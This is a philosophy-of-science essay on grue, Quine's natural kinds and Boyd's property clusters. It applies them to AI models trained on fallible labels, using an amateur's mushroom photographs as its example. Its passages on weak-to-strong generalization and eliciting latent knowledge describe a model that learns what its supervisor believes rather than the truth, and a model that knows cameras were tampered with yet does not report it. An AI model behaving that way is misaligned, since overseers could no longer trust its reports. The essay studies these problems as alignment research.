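# Natural kinds, property clusters and natural abstractions: can they single out the true concept behind fallible labels?

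## Two concepts that fit the same labels

Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. A chemist who finds that one piece of copper conducts electricity expects the next piece to conduct it too. Not every regularity supports this step. If one man in a room is a third son, that gives no reason to think the other men there are third sons (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*). Many philosophers trace the difference to how we sort things. Copper is a *natural kind*, a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and so supports induction, whereas the men are grouped only by the room they happen to be in.

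Philosophers of science have long asked what makes a grouping natural, and how a learner could find the natural groupings from a limited number of examples. These questions now have practical importance in machine learning. Developers train AI models on examples that people or weaker models have labelled, sometimes wrongly, and hope the models will learn the concept the labeller was trying to apply.

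### Green and grue

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nothing in past regularities guarantees that they will continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman accepted this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), he asked instead why we treat some conjectures as legitimate and dismiss others that the data support equally well.

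The example needs an invented word and a date. Take 1 January 2030. An object is *grue* if

- someone examines it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before that date and it is blue.

*Bleen* swaps the two colours, so a thing is bleen if it is examined before the date and is blue, or is not examined before the date and is green. Nothing has to change colour to be grue or bleen. A grue emerald dug up in 2031 is blue and always was.

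Every emerald in a gemmologist's notebook was green and was examined before 2030, so every one was also grue. Any entry that supports "all emeralds are green" therefore supports "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, yet the two hypotheses give incompatible predictions about an emerald first examined in 2031. Waiting does not help much. Burke, in *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction*, set the date at 1 January 2000, and every green emerald first examined since then counts against that version of grue. But infinitely many versions have dates still in the future, and they fit every emerald examined so far.

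Most people first object that grue is a trick because its definition mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap, a leading philosopher of science of the period, argued more carefully that predicates fit for induction should be purely qualitative, with no reference to particular times or places. Goodman replied that whether a predicate mentions a date depends on the language one starts from. If a community grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words, we would have to mention a date to explain "green" to them. A thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 1 January 2030, or if it is bleen and nobody examines it before then. The two languages are symmetrical in grammar and in meaning, so we can't identify the good predicate from the words alone.

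An appeal to simplicity meets the same reply, since what counts as simple also depends on the language. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, try to choose between the hypotheses by counting features. Suppose a learner sees two features of each stone, the time and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire, and predicts green or blue. "Emeralds are green, sapphires are blue" depends on one feature, while the grue hypothesis depends on both, so a learner that prefers hypotheses with few features will choose green. This works only if someone has already decided to record the answers as green or blue. If they are recorded as grue or bleen, the ordinary hypothesis needs the time and the grue hypothesis does not. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world",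 we should expect clumsy descriptions and bad predictions. That seems right, but it leaves open what the grain is and how a learner would come to follow it.

Goodman called green, unlike grue, a *projectible* concept, meaning that its observed instances give reason to expect the same of unobserved ones.

### Goodman's answer: past use

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate that covers the same things, to project from old cases to new ones. "Green" has centuries of such use and "grue" has almost none. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the examined cases equally well, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has support, no known case violates it, some cases remain to be examined, and better-entrenched rivals override every hypothesis that conflicts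 with it. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the first three conditions and neither overrides the other, Goodman counts both as "nonprojectible".

This describes how people choose their predicates but gives no reason to think the choice is reliable. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, draws the uncomfortable conclusion that whether an induction is proper now depends on the language the reasoner happens to speak. Because grue's date is still ahead, a community that had always used the word would have been as successful with emeralds as we have been. Grue is therefore a problem even for a defender of Goodman who argues that languages take shape in contact with the world, and that words which led people badly astray would have dropped out.

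Entrenchment offers even less to a learner that is just starting, because it has no past use to consult. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that solving many problems and noting which concepts worked does not, by itself, give such a learner a basis for predicting the next answer. Even if it has learned the complete answer to every earlier problem, every possible answer to the next problem occurs equally often among all the logically possible sequences of problems that begin this way. Favouring concepts that worked before is itself an induction, one level up. The learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes it prefer one hypothesis to another beyond how well they fit the data.

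A large AI model trained on human text is not a new learner in this pure sense, because it has absorbed much of the human record, in which "green" is common and "grue" appears in some philosophy papers. This may well be enough to keep it from learning grue instead of green. But human habits of speech may not govern everything the model learns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses predictive features that deep networks detect and people cannot understand, and our record of past use gives no guidance about those features.

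Hatef discusses Goodman's idea of entrenchment in language alongside two other proposals. W. V. Quine traced good predicates to an inherited sense of similarity, and Richard Boyd traced them to causes that hold clusters of properties together.

### The amateur's mushrooms

The rival concepts that matter in machine learning are usually ordinary, unlike grue. The death cap, for example, is a deadly mushroom whose cap is usually greenish but sometimes white, and some other species have green caps too. Suppose an amateur labels 1,000 mushroom photographs to train an image model and goes by cap colour alone, labelling every green cap "death cap" and everything else "harmless".

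| Photographs | What they show | The amateur's label |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | green death caps | death cap |
| 50 | green look-alikes | death cap (wrong) |
| 50 | white death caps | harmless (wrong) |
| 450 | harmless mushrooms with caps of other colours | harmless |

The amateur is the *supervisor*, the fallible source of the labels. The image model is the *student*, which is more capable than the supervisor and has usually already been trained on a lot of other data. The *true concept* is the one the supervisor is trying to apply, here "death cap". The *supervisor-error concept* is the one that matches what the supervisor would say, including mistakes, here "has a green cap".

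Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement in an experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than they are.

However many labels the amateur supplies, the labels alone do not determine how to classify the next photograph. Twenty new photographs can be sorted into death caps and harmless mushrooms in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. All of these sortings are compatible with the 1,000 labels, and any given photograph is a death cap in exactly half of them. Ebtekar and colleagues use this count. The student's choice among the sortings depends on its inductive bias, and what the bias must do depends on whether the training labels contain the mistakes.

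**Clean labels.** Suppose first that the hundred awkward photographs were left out of the training set. The remaining 900 labels are all correct, and both "death cap" and "has a green cap" fit them. The two concepts give different answers only later, when someone photographs a white death cap. Grue has the same structure, except that the answers diverge after a date rather than on an unfamiliar combination of features. Burke gives a related example from real life, in which people long counted whales as fish because they relied on too narrow a range of features. In machine learning, Aaronson and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel is always red. The network would fit those labels equally well if it had also learned to swap its answers when the pixel is yellow. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about honesty.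 If a human trains a model on answers that contain no mistakes, "tell the truth" and "tell what the human thinks is the truth" fit them equally well, so the training doesn't favor the first over the second.

The remedies for grue work poorly here. Cap colour is a single feature, while recognising a death cap takes several (the cup at the base of the stem, the white gills, the ring), so a preference for few features favours the wrong concept. Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for learners with that preference, but it requires new cases to resemble the training cases on all the features that either concept uses, and a white death cap differs from them in cap colour. Entrenchment doesn't help either, because few predicates are better entrenched than "green", so Goodman's rule at best leaves the two concepts tied. A single correctly labelled white death cap would be enough to refute "has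 a green cap".

**Flawed labels.** If we put the hundred photographs of white death caps back, "has a green cap" fits all 1,000 labels and "death cap" fits 900, so the labels now favour the wrong concept. More labels from the same amateur will widen the gap, because the amateur will call the next white death cap harmless too.

It matters that the errors are *systematic*, meaning they recur on a recognisable type of case. If an expert who knows the species perfectly hit the wrong key on a hundred photographs at random, no simple rule would reproduce those slips. A student could match them only by memorising exceptions, so "death cap", which fits 900 of the 1,000 labels, would probably be the best simple concept available. The amateur's errors, however, follow a rule simpler than the truth. Burns and colleagues likewise distinguish uniform label noise from the errors of their weak supervisors,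 which depend on the particular example and which they regard as much harder to deal with.

Another difference from grue is that someone who projects grue will be wrong about emeralds, while a student that learns "has a green cap" from the amateur's photographs will be right about what it was trained to predict, the amateur's next label. As induction about labels, there is nothing wrong with this. The developers want the student to treat the labels as imperfect evidence about mushrooms, but the training procedure, taken at face value, doesn't require this.

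### Availability and selection

Burns and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting the strong model to do better than its supervisor. The strong model could learn to imitate the supervisor, including its errors, "since that is what we would naively train it to do". But a model with wide earlier training should already have good representations of the things we care about, so the supervisor only has to draw them out rather than teach them from scratch.

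The hope has two parts. *Availability* means that the student already has a simple internal representation of the true concept. For example, an image model trained on thousands of correctly captioned pictures of fungi may represent death caps, including white ones, as a single group. *Selection* means that training on the supervisor's labels leads the student to use that representation rather than a rival. Selection requires availability, but a student can have the right representation without using it. It might represent the white mushroom as a death cap and still output "harmless" because that output matches the labels.

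A well-known problem in AI alignment assumes that the true concept is available to the model and asks how to select it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine on screen while something terrible happens out of view. The model's predictions draw on this fact, but it is hard to train the model to report the tampering because the people who write the training answers can see only the screen.

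Theories of why students sometimes surpass their supervisors are largely theories of selection. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing theories assume that the student can represent more than its teacher, that its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily or in a different way, or that training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. Timing also mattered in Oh, Song and Yun's analysis, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025). With plentiful data, their student corrected wrong labels early in training, but training it for too long could then make it worse.

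Greater capability does not by itself protect a student from errors in its labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a student that learns linearly from its labels inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest error. Any competent image model can represent a green cap, so it could inherit a labelling error tied to that feature.

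Li and Cai also construct two worlds that have the same inputs and the same supervisor labels, and differ only in the true labels. A student trained by one of the supervisors performs better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which world the student is in, so finding out requires some correct labels.

Availability can also work against the hope, because the supervisor-error concept may be available too. Burns and colleagues list the availability of this concept as one way their experiments differ from the situation they are meant to represent. Their large models may never have learned features suited to imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably have prominent representations of how humans behave. A student that has read years of beginners' posts on mushroom forums may be able to use the concept "what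 a beginner takes for a death cap" as easily as "death cap".

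## Quine's answer: an inherited sense of similarity

When two concepts fit the same examples, a learner's inductive bias determines which one the learner applies to new cases. W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) traces the human bias to an innate tendency to find some things more alike than others. Quine thought that natural selection shaped this sense of similarity and that science gradually corrects it.

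### From ravens to kinds

Quine begins with two puzzles about evidence, grue and a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel pointed out that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so it is an instance of the second sentence. If instances support a generalisation, and equivalent sentences share their support, then the leaf is evidence that all ravens are black, and we could gather evidence about ravens without looking at any.

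Quine replies that instances support a generalisation only when its predicates are projectible, and that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. He counts "raven" and "black" as projectible, but not "non-raven" and "non-black". A black raven therefore supports "All ravens are black" directly and the equivalent "All non-black things are non-ravens" indirectly, while the leaf supports neither. Many later philosophers instead accept that the leaf is evidence, but only very weak evidence, because there are so many more non-black things than ravens. That reply is harder to accept for grue, since nobody wants to say that green emeralds are even weak evidence for blue ones.

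Quine then proposes that a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of a kind. Non-black things are too miscellaneous to be a kind. Green things are a kind and grue things are not, because two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one resembles a blue one. Goodman had hoped to argue in the opposite direction, and *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates* quotes his suggestion that a theory of projectibility might let us tell genuine kinds from artificial ones. Because Quine defines projectibility in terms of kinds, he has to explain what a kind is.

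### Why similarity resists definition

Kind and similarity are nearly one notion. We can say that things are similar when they belong to the same kind, or that a kind is a set of similar things. The main difference is that similarity comes in degrees, whereas a thing either belongs to a kind or doesn't. A clear definition of one would nearly define the other, but Quine finds no satisfactory definition of either.

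The obvious definition of similarity, which counts shared properties, fails if any set of things counts as a property, because every pair then shares the same number. On this definition, a raven is more like a crow than like a teapot only if it shares more properties with the crow. But take a world that contains only a raven, a crow, a leaf and a teapot, which form 16 sets, including the empty one. The raven and the crow belong together to four of them: the set of just those two, and the sets that add the leaf, the teapot or both. The raven and the teapot also belong together to four. In a world of *n* things, any two share 2^(n−2) sets, and in an infinite world every pair shares infinitely many. The physicist Satosi Watanabe made the same count in the 1960s and called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, since it makes the duckling as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

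We wanted to use similarity to separate genuine properties, such as being black or having feathers, from others, such as "being a raven or a teapot". It would therefore be circular to count only genuine properties when measuring similarity.

Defining kinds by similarity is no more successful. Suppose we pick a typical member, the paradigm, and a limiting case, the foil, and say that the kind contains everything that resembles the paradigm more than the foil does. If the paradigm is a red ball, a blue ball may well resemble it more than a red scarf does. Then any foil that lets in the scarf will also let in the blue ball, so we never get the set of red things. Carnap had tried a subtler definition along these lines, which Goodman refuted (course handout *Natural kinds*, 2016). Similarity also may not be enough to make a kind. In an example from *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, a factory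 stamps out perfect copies of an object, but this does not create a natural kind.

### A spacing of qualities

Quine accepts that we have a working sense of similarity, which psychologists can study through behaviour. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine argues that without some "prior spacing of qualities" the animal could never form a habit, because all new stimuli would be equally similar to the red circle. The animal can't have learned all of this spacing from examples, because learning from examples already requires some spacing.

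Children rely on this sense of similarity when they learn words. A child who hears adults call a few things "yellow" has to guess what else the word covers. The guess is usually good because the adults judge the similarity of colours in much the same way as the child does. Quine calls the success of induction in word learning a "put-up job" because it requires only that our sense of similarity match our neighbours'. But to infer correctly that a mushroom is poisonous because it looks like the last poisonous one, we need a sense of similarity that matches nature.

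Someone who judges mushrooms by colour, as the amateur does, will quickly learn which ones the amateur *calls* death caps, but may still have little idea which ones are deadly.

Quine appeals to Darwin to explain why our innate groupings fit nature's regularities so well. If people inherit their spacing of qualities, then a spacing that leads to better predictions will tend to spread, because creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. Quine doesn't try to explain why nature has regularities at all. He thinks it is an established fact that it does, and that it is hard to see what would count as an explanation.

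### How science revises the standard

The inherited standard is only a starting point, and Quine's main example of its limits is colour. Colour dominates our sense of similarity and is useful for gathering food, since ripe fruit often differs in colour from unripe, but it is of little use in basic science. Quine remarks that if people had to live by basic science alone, natural selection would start to favour the colour-blind. Chemists once relied heavily on colour to classify the elements, as Hatef notes, but the periodic table orders them by atomic number, which we cannot see.

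Zoologists have regrouped animals in the same way. A marsupial mouse looks much more like a house mouse than like a kangaroo, but it is more closely related to the kangaroo. Quine writes that, by the theoretical standard, things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine".

In the last stage, each science replaces the general notion of similarity with a measure defined in its own terms. A chemist can compare two samples by taking pairs of molecules, one from each sample, and counting how many pairs match in their atoms and in how the atoms are joined. A zoologist can compare two animals by how recently they had a common ancestor.

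The concept of solubility went through this change. Before chemists understood molecular structure, calling an undissolved lump of sugar soluble meant roughly that it was of the same kind as lumps that had dissolved. Once they could describe the structure that makes sugar dissolve, they no longer needed the words "of the same kind". Quine took a science's ability to do without a general notion of kind as a sign of its maturity.

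Bertrand Russell had expected something similar. According to *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Russell (1948) observed that we confidently say seals bark after hearing half a dozen do so, because we already assume that either all seals bark or none do. He regarded this reliance on natural kinds as a stage on the way to fundamental laws of a different sort.

Chemists still sort substances by element, so only the all-purpose notion disappears. Quine seems to have become more doubtful about kinds than about similarity. Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*, quotes a note in which Quine writes that relative similarity is objective and natural kinds are not, and that biological species are unusually clean-cut. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, likewise accepts that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that the natural ones form a general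 class.

### Testing the argument

The evolutionary part of the essay, which carries most of the weight, has six steps:

1. Nobody can learn from examples without a prior standard of what resembles what.
2. Human beings inherit such a standard.
3. Ancestors whose standard gave them wrong expectations tended to leave fewer descendants.
4. So our inherited standard fits the regularities on which our ancestors' lives depended.
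5. Those regularities also hold in cases that nobody has examined yet.
6. So inductions that follow the inherited standard are generally reliable.

The first premise is close to certain if "standard of resemblance" means any inductive bias, since Ebtekar and colleagues' count shows that a learner without one has no basis for its next answer. The premise is less certain if the phrase means similarity in particular. Hatef cites Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that students learn concepts such as mass and force together, through the laws that connect them, rather than by noticing that instances look alike. Other writers reply that students do notice similarities, but between whole problems. Hatef doubts that a sense of similarity built for ordinary objects can extend to problems about charge distributions and electric fields.

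The second premise holds in general, but its details are less certain. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that colour does not seem to come first. He pointed out that children learn colour words late, despite their parents' efforts, and that they find "apple" easier than "yellow". He suspected that the ability to tell objects apart is innate, or at least develops long before language, and that some kinds may be innate too. *Evolution Quotes* (2012), a blog post on Quine's essay, suggests that we inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity rather than the standards themselves.

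Hatef collects experiments that also count against the idea that people have a fixed map of qualities in their heads. On a map, the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, but people say that an ellipse is like a circle and seldom that a circle is like an ellipse. Two different points on a map also can't be closer together than a point is to itself, yet if we judge similarity by how often people confuse letters, C is more similar to O than W is to W. Quine's "spacing" of qualities is therefore a simplification, but his argument can survive this, because any inherited bias that selection could act on would be enough.

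The usual objection to the third premise is that selection favours reproduction, not truth. Suppose that one rustle in twenty comes from a predator, and that an animal loses 1 unit of energy by fleeing and 100 by staying put when there is a predator. An animal that treats every rustle as a predator loses 1 unit per rustle, while one that treats every rustle as wind loses 5 on average. The first animal is wrong nineteen times in twenty and the second only once, but the first will leave more descendants.

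In Hatef's terms, evolution gives us reason to expect our sense of similarity to track survival, but no separate reason to expect it to track truth. I think the objection is correct but easy to overstate.

Fleeing from rustles helps an animal only if predators are more likely to be nearby when it hears a rustle than when it hears nothing, so even the nervous animal's grouping follows a real pattern. But that grouping would not suit some other purposes, such as counting predators.

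The fourth step has the same limit. Our ancestors' lives depended on medium-sized things that they could see, touch and eat, and a standard of similarity that fits those things may fit little else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the categories that played a role in our evolutionary history are not always the ones used in mature sciences, so innate categories may deserve less trust than scientific ones.

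The grue problem returns with the fifth premise, that the regularities continue. Grue's date is still in the future, so a tribe whose inherited sense of similarity followed grue would so far have eaten the same food and raised as many children as we have. Natural selection acts only on what has already happened, so it cannot have favoured us over them.

One could reply that a brain that followed grue would need some sort of internal calendar, which would use energy. That may well explain why evolution produced people who project green, but it isn't evidence about the colour of an emerald that someone digs up in 2031.

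### Using biology to defend induction

Biologists reached the theory of evolution by induction, so Quine is using the results of induction to explain why induction works. Sankey's *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited* discusses a distinction that makes this circularity look less serious. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, while a rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to show that the rule itself is reliable. Quine's argument is only rule-circular, because "induction is reliable" is not a premise of evolutionary theory.

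But the grue tribe could give a rule-circular argument too. Its members could say that ancestors who grouped things by grue prospered, so grue groupings fit nature, and emeralds first examined in the 2030s will therefore be blue. Since each side can use its own rule to support that rule, this kind of argument can't show which side is right.

Quine saw the circle but didn't think it was a problem, because he denied that there is any "first philosophy", a standpoint prior to science from which a philosopher could certify scientific methods. He wrote elsewhere that epistemology "is only science self-applied". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, if this is circular, he simply accepts the circularity.

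This reply is quite useful to someone who already accepts biology and wants to know how far to trust a particular habit of sorting things. Biology can show where the habit works and where it fails, as it did with the marsupial mouse. The reply offers nothing to someone who doubts all induction, though Quine thought that nobody could offer such a person anything.

Sankey instead holds that induction is reliable because the world contains kinds whose members share essential properties, whether or not anyone can prove this without using induction. If all platypuses share a genetic code that gives them webbed feet, then an inference from observed platypuses to the rest will be correct. Stathis Psillos had objected to Sankey's earlier work that we still need an independent way to tell good inductions from bad ones. That objection seems decisive for someone choosing between green and grue, because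 even if the world makes one of the two inductions reliable, the reasoner still needs to know which.

### Leaving the choice to science

Quine's later stages hand the choice of predicates over to science. Hatef defends this policy against three challenges.

Science is itself inductive, so if induction needs projectible predicates, scientists must already have some before they can discover any. One attempted answer starts from the fact that scientists often generalise from very few cases. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with a fairly small number of oil drops, and Erwin Chargaff based his rules about the composition of DNA on nine types of organism. Such inferences are safe when the sample belongs to a uniform kind, but as Hatef says, this assumes the kinds we were looking for.

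Hatef's own answer is that our reason to believe in scientific kinds comes from philosophical arguments for realism, not from scientific method. Realism is the view that successful theories describe the world roughly as it is. Scientists formed the concept of a quark, but quarks, unlike money, do not depend on people to exist. Hatef concedes that the answer fails if the arguments for realism themselves rest on induction. This is a serious risk, because the best-known argument infers that theories are roughly true from the fact that their truth would best explain their success. Sankey groups such inferences with induction, since both reach conclusions that go beyond their premises.

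**Trusting science may not solve the problem of induction.** Internalists hold that a reasoner is justified only if they can see how the premises support the conclusion. Externalists hold that a reliable process is enough. The problems of induction trouble mainly internalists, so an answer that relies on the reliability of science might seem not to address them. Hatef replies that Goodman, unlike Hume, took the inductive rule for granted and asked only which predicates to use with it. We can then trust science to supply the predicates without relying on it to justify the rule. This reply works for Goodman's question but doesn't answer Hume's question of whether the rule itself is justified.

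**Our sense of similarity may mislead scientists too.** If it tracks what matters for survival, and all our sorting depends on it, scientific categories could have the same faults. Hatef answers that as scientists learn, they replace intuitive similarity with similarity based on theory. In one study he cites, beginners judged the similarity of fish by their form, while experts also considered their ecology. In another, taxonomists sorted trees largely by form, while landscape workers sorted them by use, into groups such as street trees and weed trees.

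These studies show that training changes people's sense of similarity, which matters for Quine's account. They are weaker evidence that training always brings that sense closer to natural kinds. "Street tree", for example, is a good category for predicting what will survive beside a road. To argue that the taxonomist's grouping is better in general, we would have to show that it supports a wider range of predictions, which raises the first challenge again.

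### A geometry of projectible properties

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, developed Quine's spacing of qualities into a geometry, most fully in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). In his theory, each quality is a dimension, and dimensions that belong together form a domain. Colour, for example, is a domain with the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. The closer two things are in the space, the more similar they are.

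Gärdenfors proposes that natural properties, the ones suited to induction, are *convex* regions of a domain. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. If two shades are both green, any shade between them should also be green. Convexity makes it possible to learn from a few examples. A learner can store one typical case for each concept and assign each new case to the concept whose typical case is nearest. With ordinary straight-line distances, the resulting regions are always convex.

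Grue fails the test because a stone that lies between two grue stones need not be grue. A green stone first examined in 2028 is grue, and so is a blue stone first examined in 2038. If we plot stones by date of first examination and by hue, from green to blue, a slightly bluish green stone first examined in 2031 lies three-tenths of the way from the first stone to the second. That stone is not grue, because a stone first examined after the cutoff date is grue only if it is blue.

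Goodman's reply about language has an exact counterpart here. Let *h* be the hue, with green at 0 and blue at 1, and define a new quality *g* that equals *h* before 2030 and 1 − *h* afterwards. If we draw the space with *g* in place of *h*, grue becomes the convex strip where *g* is below one half, and green becomes a non-convex region that breaks at 2030. Convexity therefore picks out green only if we have already chosen hue as the dimension. Gärdenfors can reply that human perception, shaped by evolution, supplies hue and not *g*, but then his criterion depends on Quine's argument and shares its weaknesses.

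Even the right space would not settle every case that matters. "Has a green cap" is a convex region of colour space, and "death cap" may also be convex in a richer space that includes the mushroom's other features. Convexity rules out a gerrymandered concept like grue, but it gives a learner no reason to prefer the species to the cap colour. Researchers have since measured convexity inside neural networks.

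McCarthy wrote in his 1987 note that AI must solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that Quine's seemed to be one to evade. A baby presumably takes a black raven as evidence that ravens are black, but has no language for the thought that non-black things are non-ravens. McCarthy suggested giving a robot a similarly restricted language for its hypotheses, which could express the first thought without being able to express the second. The robot could still reason about those hypotheses in another language with full logic.

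This would deal with the green leaf, but it would deal with grue only if the designer also left grue out of the vocabulary, and that choice would rely on the designer's own sense of similarity. McCarthy left open what the restricted language should contain. Nobody writes that vocabulary for a network that learns its own internal features from data.

### Where an inherited sense of similarity deserves trust

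Quine never claimed to prove that nature will go on much as before. If we grant that it will, his argument supports trusting a sense of similarity only for the tasks that shaped it, under the conditions in which it developed, and to the precision those tasks required. Human colour vision is a good guide to ripeness in daylight because our ancestors lost food when they misjudged ripeness. That history gives us no reason to expect things of the same colour to share an atomic structure, or a white mushroom to be safe because the deadly ones we have seen were green.

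## Boyd's answer: clusters of properties held together by causes

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, explained good groupings through causes in the things being sorted, whereas Quine explained them through the creatures that do the sorting. On Boyd's account, a grouping supports induction when something in the world keeps its members' properties together. For example, a white death cap is deadly because it comes from the same stock as the green ones, even though it looks different to us.

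### Why projectibility depends on theory

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, begins with a difficulty in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke's view of substances. Locke thought that the hidden structure of a substance causes the properties we observe, but that people draw the boundaries between kinds of substance more or less as they please. Suppose every sample of some kind has dissolved in acid because of its structure. We can expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think its structure is similar. An arbitrary definition gives us no such reason, and Boyd adds that it would not even give us grounds for a guess. Yet chemists do have general knowledge of substances, so their categories can't be arbitrary.

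His own account of how they manage it is an argument in seven steps:

1. Scientists take data as strong support for a theory only if the theory is projectible to begin with and the data also count against its projectible rivals.
2. They judge a theory projectible if it fits well with the best-confirmed theories they already hold.
3. That fit depends on what they believe about unobservable things as well as observable ones. Two sets of background theories could agree about every observation and still favour new hypotheses that make different predictions.
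4. Scientists revise these judgements when they revise their background theories.
5. So the judgements rest on experience, and they are reliable only if the background theories contain real knowledge.
6. This knowledge goes beyond the observations that the theories predict.
7. The best explanation is that the background theories are roughly true, including about things nobody can observe.

Suppose a toxicologist finds poison in ten death caps, all picked on a Tuesday. She will expect poison in the eleventh death cap, but she won't seriously consider that mushrooms picked on Tuesdays are poisonous, even though the data fit both ideas. She knows from biology that a mushroom's chemistry depends on its species, not on the day of the week it was picked.

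Boyd expects many empiricists, who are wary of claims about the unobservable, to accept everything except the seventh step. They can treat background theories as a record of which inductions have worked, so that scientists who use them are making inductions about induction. With or without the seventh step, no rule of induction can pick out good hypotheses without help from experience. Boyd concludes that successful induction always requires us to fit our categories to the causal structure of the world, a fit he calls *accommodation*. He thinks every science needs such categories, whereas Quine had expected mature sciences to outgrow the general notion of a kind.

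The argument describes people who already have good theories. It doesn't explain how anyone got the first ones, and the third step implies that people who start from different theories may trust different hypotheses. Boyd accepts this, and he thinks the search for principles of induction that we could justify before any experience has failed.

### What a homeostatic property cluster is

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. Boyd borrows the word for causes that keep a set of properties together. A *homeostatic property cluster* has two components:

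- a family of properties that often occur together, and
- the mechanisms that make them occur together.

*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) quotes an earlier formulation by Boyd that allows for two sorts of mechanism. Some of the properties may favour the presence of the others, an underlying process may maintain them all, or both.

Scientists have to discover which properties and mechanisms belong to the definition, and how much each one counts. A kind such as gold has a strict condition for membership, since every atom with 79 protons is gold and no other atom is. A cluster kind usually has no such condition, so a member may lack some of the properties, or some of the mechanisms may have stopped working. In a few cases there will be no fact about whether the thing belongs. Boyd doesn't regard this vagueness as a defect that better science would remove, because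 a sharp definition would misdescribe causes that shade into one another.

### The death cap as a cluster

Boyd's main examples are biological species. A typical death cap mushroom has a greenish cap, white gills, a ring on the stem and a cup at the base. It lives in partnership with the roots of a tree and contains amatoxins, poisons that destroy the liver. Individual specimens can lack several of these properties. The ring may fall off, a picker may leave the cup in the ground, and some caps are white.

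Several causes keep the cluster together. Death caps mate with one another and not with other species, so the same genes keep circulating among them. Those genes make them develop similarly, and mushrooms that inherit genes that work poorly together tend to leave fewer offspring. Boyd includes interbreeding in the definition of sexually reproducing species, because biologists think the other shared properties depend on it.

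This gives the toxicologist, who has tested only green death caps, a reason to expect poison in a white one. The white mushroom belongs to the same breeding population and has inherited the same machinery for making amatoxins. She has no comparable reason to expect poison in a green-capped mushroom of another species, because nothing links green caps in general to amatoxins.

This is easy to miss in the amateur's photographs. Of the 500 mushrooms with green caps, 450 are death caps, so a green cap is a 90% reliable sign of poison. But that figure depends on the mixture of species in the amateur's woods. In a forest with the same number of green look-alikes but a tenth as many death caps, only 45 of 95 green-capped mushrooms would be deadly, or 47%, even though the link between the species and the poison would be just as strong.

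Species also show why Boyd accepts vague borders. If two populations of death caps stopped exchanging genes, they would slowly diverge, and for a long time nobody could say whether they were one species or two. As Darwin observed, new species arise through such intermediate populations. A rule that forced every specimen into one species or the other would hide the variation on which evolution depends.

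### From "gene" to "fish fork"

According to Boyd, the more we use a category for induction or explanation, the more closely its definition should follow causes in the world rather than convention. He puts "gene" at one end of this scale. Geneticists use it to predict and explain inheritance, so its definition should contain very little convention. He puts "fish fork" at the other end, where the definition can be largely arbitrary because people who lay tables need only agree on which fork it is.

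Being legally married in New York State falls between them. The law requires consent, a psychological notion that we also use to explain and predict what people do. It also involves matters that depend much more on convention, such as whether a member of the clergy was properly ordained. The category "mushroom that traders may sell as food" would similarly mix toxicology and regulation.

The scale seems to rank uses of a category rather than the things in it. Hacking's *On Boyd* (1991) points out that the category "fish fork" interacts with the dining habits of the elite and with the makers of expensive silverware. A historian of that trade could use the category to make good inductions, and would then have to defer to the facts about who made these forks and why.

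### Emeralds after the date

Boyd's account suggests a reason for rejecting grue. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb much of the red and violet light. The date when someone first examines a stone does not affect its colour. The emeralds that people will first examine after 1 January 2030 are already in the ground and formed in the same way as the earlier finds. They would be blue only if some mechanism switched the colour of new finds at that date, and we know of none.

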